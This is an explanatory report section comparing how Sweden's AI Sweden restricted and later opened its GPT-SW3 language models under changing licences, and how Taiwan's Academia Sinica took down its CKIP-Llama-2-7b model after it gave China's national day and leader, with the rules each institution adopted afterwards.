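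## GPT-SW3 and CKIP-Llama: a model held back and a model taken down by their developers

GPT-NL has required a licence since its first release. Sweden's GPT-SW3 also required one when it was released in January 2023, but its developers opened it to everybody ten months later. In October 2023, a researcher in Taiwan put an experimental model called CKIP-Llama-2-7b online for anyone to try, without first restricting access. Its developers took it down within days, after it had named China's president as the national leader. Few publicly funded developers are known to have held back a finished model or taken one down, so this section examines who made these decisions, what rules they followed and what has changed since.

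### Who could get GPT-SW3

GPT-SW3 is a family of models for English, Icelandic and the Scandinavian languages, in sizes from 126 million to 40 billion parameters. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, built it with the research institute RISE and WASP, a research programme that the Wallenberg foundation funds. The company that hosts AI Sweden, Lindholmen Science Park, is the licensor of the models.

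Project partners were testing an early version by June 2022, according to AI Sweden's *What would you do with a large, generative language model?* (2022). The group of users then grew twice and later seems to have shrunk.

| Date | Who could get access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Project partners | Testing in real applications |
| January 2023 | Approved applicants from Nordic companies, universities and public bodies | A restrictive licence and a duty to give feedback |
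| November 2023 | Anyone | A permissive licence that allows commercial use |
| July 2026, for at least one model | Approved applicants from European universities and research organisations | Research use only |

In *GPT-SW3 Pre-release*, Gillblad (2023), AI Sweden's scientific director, explained why the January 2023 release was cautious. People might use the models to write hateful, offensive or misleading text, and the models might contain sensitive information and biases from their training data. But Gillblad also thought the only way to understand these problems was to let people try the models on real tasks. Giving the weights to a limited group was a way to start learning without publishing them.

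WASP (2023) announced in the same week that every applicant would have to accept a licence and pass a manual check. The conditions are in an appendix to AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 license*. Applicants had to:

- belong to a Nordic organisation that could test and use large language models
- give an email address at that organisation and a Hugging Face user name
- describe briefly what they wanted to do with the models
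- point to a recent piece of work, such as an article or a program, if they applied as individuals
- agree to share their feedback openly

For individual applications, this comes close to a formal withholding procedure. Lindholmen reviews each application against written criteria and decides whether to grant access, and adding a user to the private Hugging Face page leaves a record. TNO has published no such criteria for GPT-NL. The arrangement also resembles the Stanford review-board proposal on a small scale, with the developer as the only reviewer.

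The criteria mostly concerned who the applicant was. None covered how an organisation would keep the weights secure or whether its project was risky. An applicant who met all the conditions could apparently expect to be accepted, because the licence gave Lindholmen discretion only over applicants who failed to meet one.

Approved users could also pass copies on to others who met the same conditions and accepted the same licence, but they had to report these recipients to Lindholmen. If everybody obeyed, the company would always have a complete list of who held the weights, which would help if it later wanted them back.

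### Why AI Sweden opened the models

*GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper on the models, lists the usual reasons for keeping weights private: commercial advantage, fear of misuse, and legal restrictions such as the EU's privacy law. It describes the developers' plan as a compromise between openness and caution. In the first phase, they would collect information about the models' behaviour and flaws to better inform their decision on whether to release them openly.

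By their account, this phase lasted about six months and showed "no significant flaws or adversarial effects". AI Sweden opened the models to everyone on 16 November 2023. According to *Open release of GPT-SW3* (Sahlgren, 2023), users' feedback had made this the natural next step.

The dates do not quite fit, since almost ten months passed between the two announcements. Perhaps the team stopped collecting feedback in the summer and spent the autumn on the new licence and the "instruct" versions, which it had trained to follow instructions and released at the same time. It is unclear how much approved users had tested those versions.

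AI Sweden does not seem to have written down in advance what would count as a significant flaw. The January announcement and the licence give no pass mark or end date for the trial, and they don't list the findings that would keep the models closed. AI Sweden warns on a model page that GPT-SW3 may produce hateful, violent or discriminatory language, so the team must have considered that risk acceptable. The team may well have been right, but outsiders have no published standard to check the decision against.

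The trial was also poorly suited to testing for the first danger on Gillblad's list. The testers had work email addresses and had promised not to cause harm, and someone planning a fraud would be unlikely to apply. Six quiet months with such users reveal little about what strangers would do. The trial was a better test for bugs, biases and leaked personal data, which well-meaning users can find by accident. But AI Sweden does not seem to have published how many people applied, how many it turned away or what the testers reported.

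Opening the models was probably reasonable all the same, because they were not very powerful. On 13 standard tests in English, the largest scored 49.7% on average, against 51.6% for DaVinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. By November 2023 anyone could download Llama 2, so withholding GPT-SW3 would have denied criminals very little. (Its training took roughly 9 × 10²² operations by the usual approximation, which is under 1% of the AI Act's later threshold for systemic risk.)

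Ekgren and colleagues do not make this argument. They favour open release because it makes models more useful, transparent and democratic and lets other researchers reproduce results. They call the debate about apocalyptic risks "greatly exaggerated" and worry more about a few companies gaining too much power. They had also found that organisations wanted models they could modify and run on their own machines, which an API would not have allowed. Given these views, the team was likely to open the models unless the trial went badly.

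### Who made the Swedish decisions

Gillblad signed the first announcement, and Magnus Sahlgren of AI Sweden's language group signed the second. Both write "we" and mention no board or vote. As licensor, Lindholmen had to grant both licences, so someone with authority to act for the company presumably agreed. It is not public whether its management discussed the risks or just approved the researchers' proposal.

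The partners' rights are also uncertain. The technical paper lists two RISE employees among its authors, and the 2023 open licence credits AI Sweden, RISE and WASP as the original creators. But the licence reserves all remaining rights to Lindholmen alone. RISE and WASP had presumably transferred their rights or agreed to let Lindholmen license the models, perhaps on conditions.

Vinnova, the Swedish government's innovation agency, funded the work through three contracts, and the Swedish Research Council helped pay for the computing. None of the published accounts mentions either funder approving the decision to restrict the weights or the later decision to release them openly. WASP, which had arranged access to the supercomputer, publicised both stages and welcomed the open release as something any company or government agency could use. WASP evidently did not object, but this does not prove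 that AI Sweden needed its consent.

This is one of the easier gaps to fill, because Vinnova is a government agency and Swedish law lets anyone request its official documents, subject to secrecy rules. Ekgren and colleagues give the contract numbers. Until someone reads the contracts, one of them may still turn out to have required open release or given Vinnova a say in it.

### A licence with a recall clause

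The licence text attached to one of the instruct models, from AI Sweden (2023), has little in common with Apache 2.0, although Ekgren and colleagues describe the open licence as a slightly modified version of it. The text lets people use, change, sell and redistribute the models. But Lindholmen may end the agreement if a user breaks the terms, if the law requires it, or to preserve the model's "safety, integrity, and lawful operation". The user must then delete every copy. Lindholmen may also rewrite the terms at its sole discretion, with 30 days' notice of any substantial change.

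Unlike the developers of Apertus, Lindholmen therefore kept the power, on paper, to recall a model that it had given to the whole world.

The earlier licence contradicted itself on this point. It granted an "irrevocable" copyright licence, but another clause let Lindholmen change the terms and required anyone who disagreed to erase the model. It also reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", which is not possible with downloaded weights.

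The open licence was looser than the first in one respect. The first listed 13 forbidden uses, including medical advice, impersonation and law enforcement, whereas the open licence refers to separate guidelines that Lindholmen sets and may change. The team had also trained the instruct models partly on FASS, the Swedish reference work on medicines, which might encourage users to ask for the medical advice that the first licence prohibited.

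Suppose a hospital discovers in March 2027 that the 20-billion-parameter model can recite part of a patient's record, and Lindholmen ends the licences on legal grounds and tells everyone to delete their copies. A university that recently applied for access would get an email and probably obey. A company that downloaded the model in December 2023 may never have given an address, and it may have passed the weights to a customer, which the licence allowed. Lindholmen would not know about the customer, because the open licence dropped the duty to report new recipients. It could take the company to arbitration in Stockholm only if it found out that the company had a copy.

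### New restrictions by 2026

In April 2026, on its general project page, *GPT-SW3*, AI Sweden still invited any individual, company or government agency to use the models under an open licence. Three months later, the download page for the 1.3-billion-parameter instruct model required applicants to belong to a European university or research organisation, have an email address there and agree to use the model only for research. AI Sweden handled requests once a week, with a six-week break in the summer.

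Swedish companies could apply to the original trial in January 2023 but now cannot, while a university in Portugal, for example, is now eligible. When AI Sweden opened the models, it listed unclear licence terms among the obstacles that organisations faced with other language models (AI Sweden announcement, November 2023). A company reading these two pages would find the terms for GPT-SW3 unclear too.

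AI Sweden does not seem to have announced or explained the change. Somebody may have switched an old form back on, or AI Sweden may have been responding deliberately to legal risk. The restriction to research organisations would fit a worry about copyright, because EU law gives them more freedom than companies to copy texts for data mining, but this is only a guess at the motive. AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 Model Card* (2022) asserted that the released files contained no personal data or copyrighted material. That claim was always hard to reconcile with Gillblad's concern about sensitive information, and the Munich ruling on memorised song lyrics would make a careful developer less sure of it.

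The form restricts new downloads from that page, but people who already had the models under the open licence could keep using them and pass them on, unless Lindholmen terminated or amended that licence. A company that the form excludes might therefore get a lawful copy from another company.

### CKIP-Llama's few days online

Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, is a publicly funded research institution that answers to the president's office rather than a ministry. Its Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing (CKIP) Lab released CKIP-Llama-2-7b on 6 October 2023. The date comes from *Taiwan ‘self-developed’ AI language model says ‘the island belongs to China’* (2023), a gleeful report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

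The lab wanted to make Meta's Llama 2 better at traditional Chinese characters, which Taiwan uses and mainland China has largely replaced with simplified ones. According to *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023), one application was generating analyses of people and events from the Ming and Qing dynasties.

The public asked about the present instead. The model gave the national day as 1 October, which is China's, rather than 10 October, which is Taiwan's. It also gave the Chinese national anthem and, according to users, the Chinese constitution. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) adds that it named Xi Jinping as the country's leader and described itself as Chinese. It gave its developers as a university and a laboratory in Shanghai.

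The cause was training data that the researcher had converted from simplified to traditional characters, which changes the script but not the content. A question-and-answer pair written in Beijing about "our" national day still gave China's national day as the answer. The lab had also used Wikipedia and abstracts of Taiwanese theses, but these evidently did not outweigh the converted data.

Fan Yun, a lawmaker from Taiwan's governing party, called the mistake a matter of information security and "cognitive warfare". Sean Liao, a politician from the opposition Kuomintang, feared that Chinese data was slipping unnoticed into the country's systems, as Global Voices recounted the following year. The model went offline on Monday 9 October, the day before Taiwan's national day, which it had got wrong.

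### Who took it down

None of these accounts names the person who ordered the removal. Academia Sinica announced it, so its leadership had at least approved it by then. The researcher, the lab's institute or the academy's president, James Liao, could have acted first. Nothing indicates that a ministry ordered the removal or that anyone cited a rule. The national day was hours away, and that may have been reason enough to remove the model without an order.

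The academy said that CKIP-Llama-2-7b was a partial result of individual researchers' work, not an official product. It also stressed that the model was unrelated to TAIDE, the language model that the government's National Science and Technology Council was developing.

James Liao said that a researcher keen to speed things up had published a program that "hadn't been fully tested yet" so that the public could help test it. In the remarks reported by Radio Free Asia, Liao complained about haste but did not accuse the researcher of publishing without permission, which suggests that no permission was necessary.

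That would fit the academy's general policy. Under Academia Sinica's *Statements*, a notice on its website in March 2026, results that researchers publish independently do not necessarily represent the institution, and the researchers are responsible for their accuracy. Only work published on the academy's behalf has to follow "established procedures". The notice does not describe those procedures, and it may have been written after the incident.

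The distinction works well for journal articles, which name their authors, but less well for a chatbot on the academy's own website, from a lab the academy runs. Readers could not be expected to know that the chatbot was one person's experiment. The distinction also weakens the academy's position in a dispute, because a researcher could invoke academic freedom to keep independent work online. However, Academia Sinica had practical control of its own website, and there is no report that the researcher resisted.

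### The rules that followed

James Liao promised an audit mechanism to prevent similar cases, and the academy promised a task force on generative AI. A report from the task force is hard to find, and so is any published rule on who must check a model before release, though the academy may have an internal rule.

More than two years later, on 24 December 2025, Academia Sinica's research-ethics office did post a short guideline on using generative AI. Its three principles are that researchers should check AI-generated content by hand, keep personal data and unpublished results out of AI tools, and disclose substantial use of AI in their work. It also makes researchers fully responsible for their own results.

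These are sensible rules for somebody who uses ChatGPT to draft a paper, but they would not have prevented the release of CKIP-Llama. The first principle comes closest, since a researcher who checked the model's answers by hand would soon have noticed the problem. But it applies only to AI output that researchers use themselves, not to the answers that a model they have published may give the public. The rules don't require anyone to approve a release or review a model under any circumstances.

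The incident had a larger effect on data policy. The Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates official failings, opened an inquiry that started from the takedown. Its 2025 report, *調查報告*, mostly blames the cabinet and the digital ministry for failing to build a supply of Taiwanese training text. It found that the TAIDE team had obtained only 58 datasets from the public sector, one agency at a time, and that the government's open-data platform carried just two of them in full. Four of 186 government websites had waived their copyright clearly enough for developers to collect their text without asking permission.

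The inquiry also covered copyright, computing power and electricity, but its main findings do not address who should approve a model's release. It does not list Academia Sinica among the bodies it obtained files from, though some of the academy's researchers gave expert advice.

One of them, Lee Yuh-Jye, said that Chinese makes up about 2% of the training data for models such as Meta's, and that Taiwan accounts for about 1% of that. Lee said it was no surprise that these models sounded like China. This is a good explanation of why the model failed, and the government partly acted on it. The TAIDE team used local government, newspaper and academic text, and released its model in April 2024. But better data would only make such mistakes rarer, so somebody still has to look for them before a model is released.

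### Would the Swedish process have worked in Taiwan?

A short restricted release would probably have caught the problem with CKIP-Llama. If the lab had given the model to 20 approved researchers for a week, one of them would surely have asked about the national day, because the holiday was approaching. Even ten questions from a colleague might have been enough. A tester might have leaked a screenshot, but the academy could have replied truthfully that the model was unfinished and not public.

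Politically embarrassing answers are unusually easy to test for, and easier than misuse, because testers ask the same questions that critics later ask. AI Sweden spent ten months on the risk of misuse, which its polite group of testers was unlikely to reveal. The Taiwanese lab skipped a check for embarrassing answers that could have taken an afternoon.

But for most of 2023, the Swedish process left a programmer in Stockholm with no employer in the field little hope of getting a model that public money had helped fund. The Taiwanese researcher had some reason to be impatient, since public testing is quick and inexpensive, and it found the fault within days. The mistake was to test in public under the academy's name without a plan for handling bad answers.

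The order of the decisions also affected how each institution could justify its own. AI Sweden could choose its reasons calmly and publish them with the application form, but Academia Sinica had to explain itself during a scandal, when a removal for technical reasons looked the same as one for political reasons. A public institution that deletes a model because of its answers about the nation might reasonably worry about the precedent. In this case the answers were clearly wrong, so the decision was easy to defend. Removing a model for an accurate but unwelcome answer would be harder to defend, and a written rule would then protect the researcher as well as the institution.

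### What taking a model down can achieve

Removing CKIP-Llama stopped people from putting new questions to it on Academia Sinica's website. It also ended the impression that the academy stood behind the model's answers, which was perhaps the main aim. It did not remove the screenshots of those answers. Global Times published its story just after midnight on 10 October, when the model was already offline, and the takedown became news abroad.

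It is less certain what happened to the weights. The press mostly describes a chat program on a website, which is simple to close. But the Control Yuan writes of a model that the institution had "released", and Liao spoke of the spirit of open-source software, so people may also have been able to download the weights. If anyone did, the academy could not ask for the copies back, because it had no list of users like the one Lindholmen kept in early 2023.

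Even if every copy had been deleted, anyone with some skill and a modest budget could have made a similar model, because its main ingredients were public: Llama 2, a Chinese adaptation of it called Atom-7B, and an open collection of Chinese instructions.

This hardly mattered to Academia Sinica. A copy on a stranger's computer that gives the wrong national day does not embarrass the academy much, because the academy no longer offers the model under its name. Withdrawal is therefore a fairly good remedy for embarrassment, but it would have been a poor one for the danger that worried Gillblad, because a person who wants to mass-produce hateful text needs only one copy, whether or not the developer still offers the model.

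Once a model's official copy is withdrawn, outsiders also cannot easily check the developer's explanation of what went wrong, a problem that neither institution discussed. Academia Sinica said that the test version was offline "for the time being", but there is no sign that a corrected version replaced it. The academy could have closed the chat page but still given the weights to researchers who applied for them, much as AI Sweden had done that January. Those researchers could then have tested whether the converted data was to blame.
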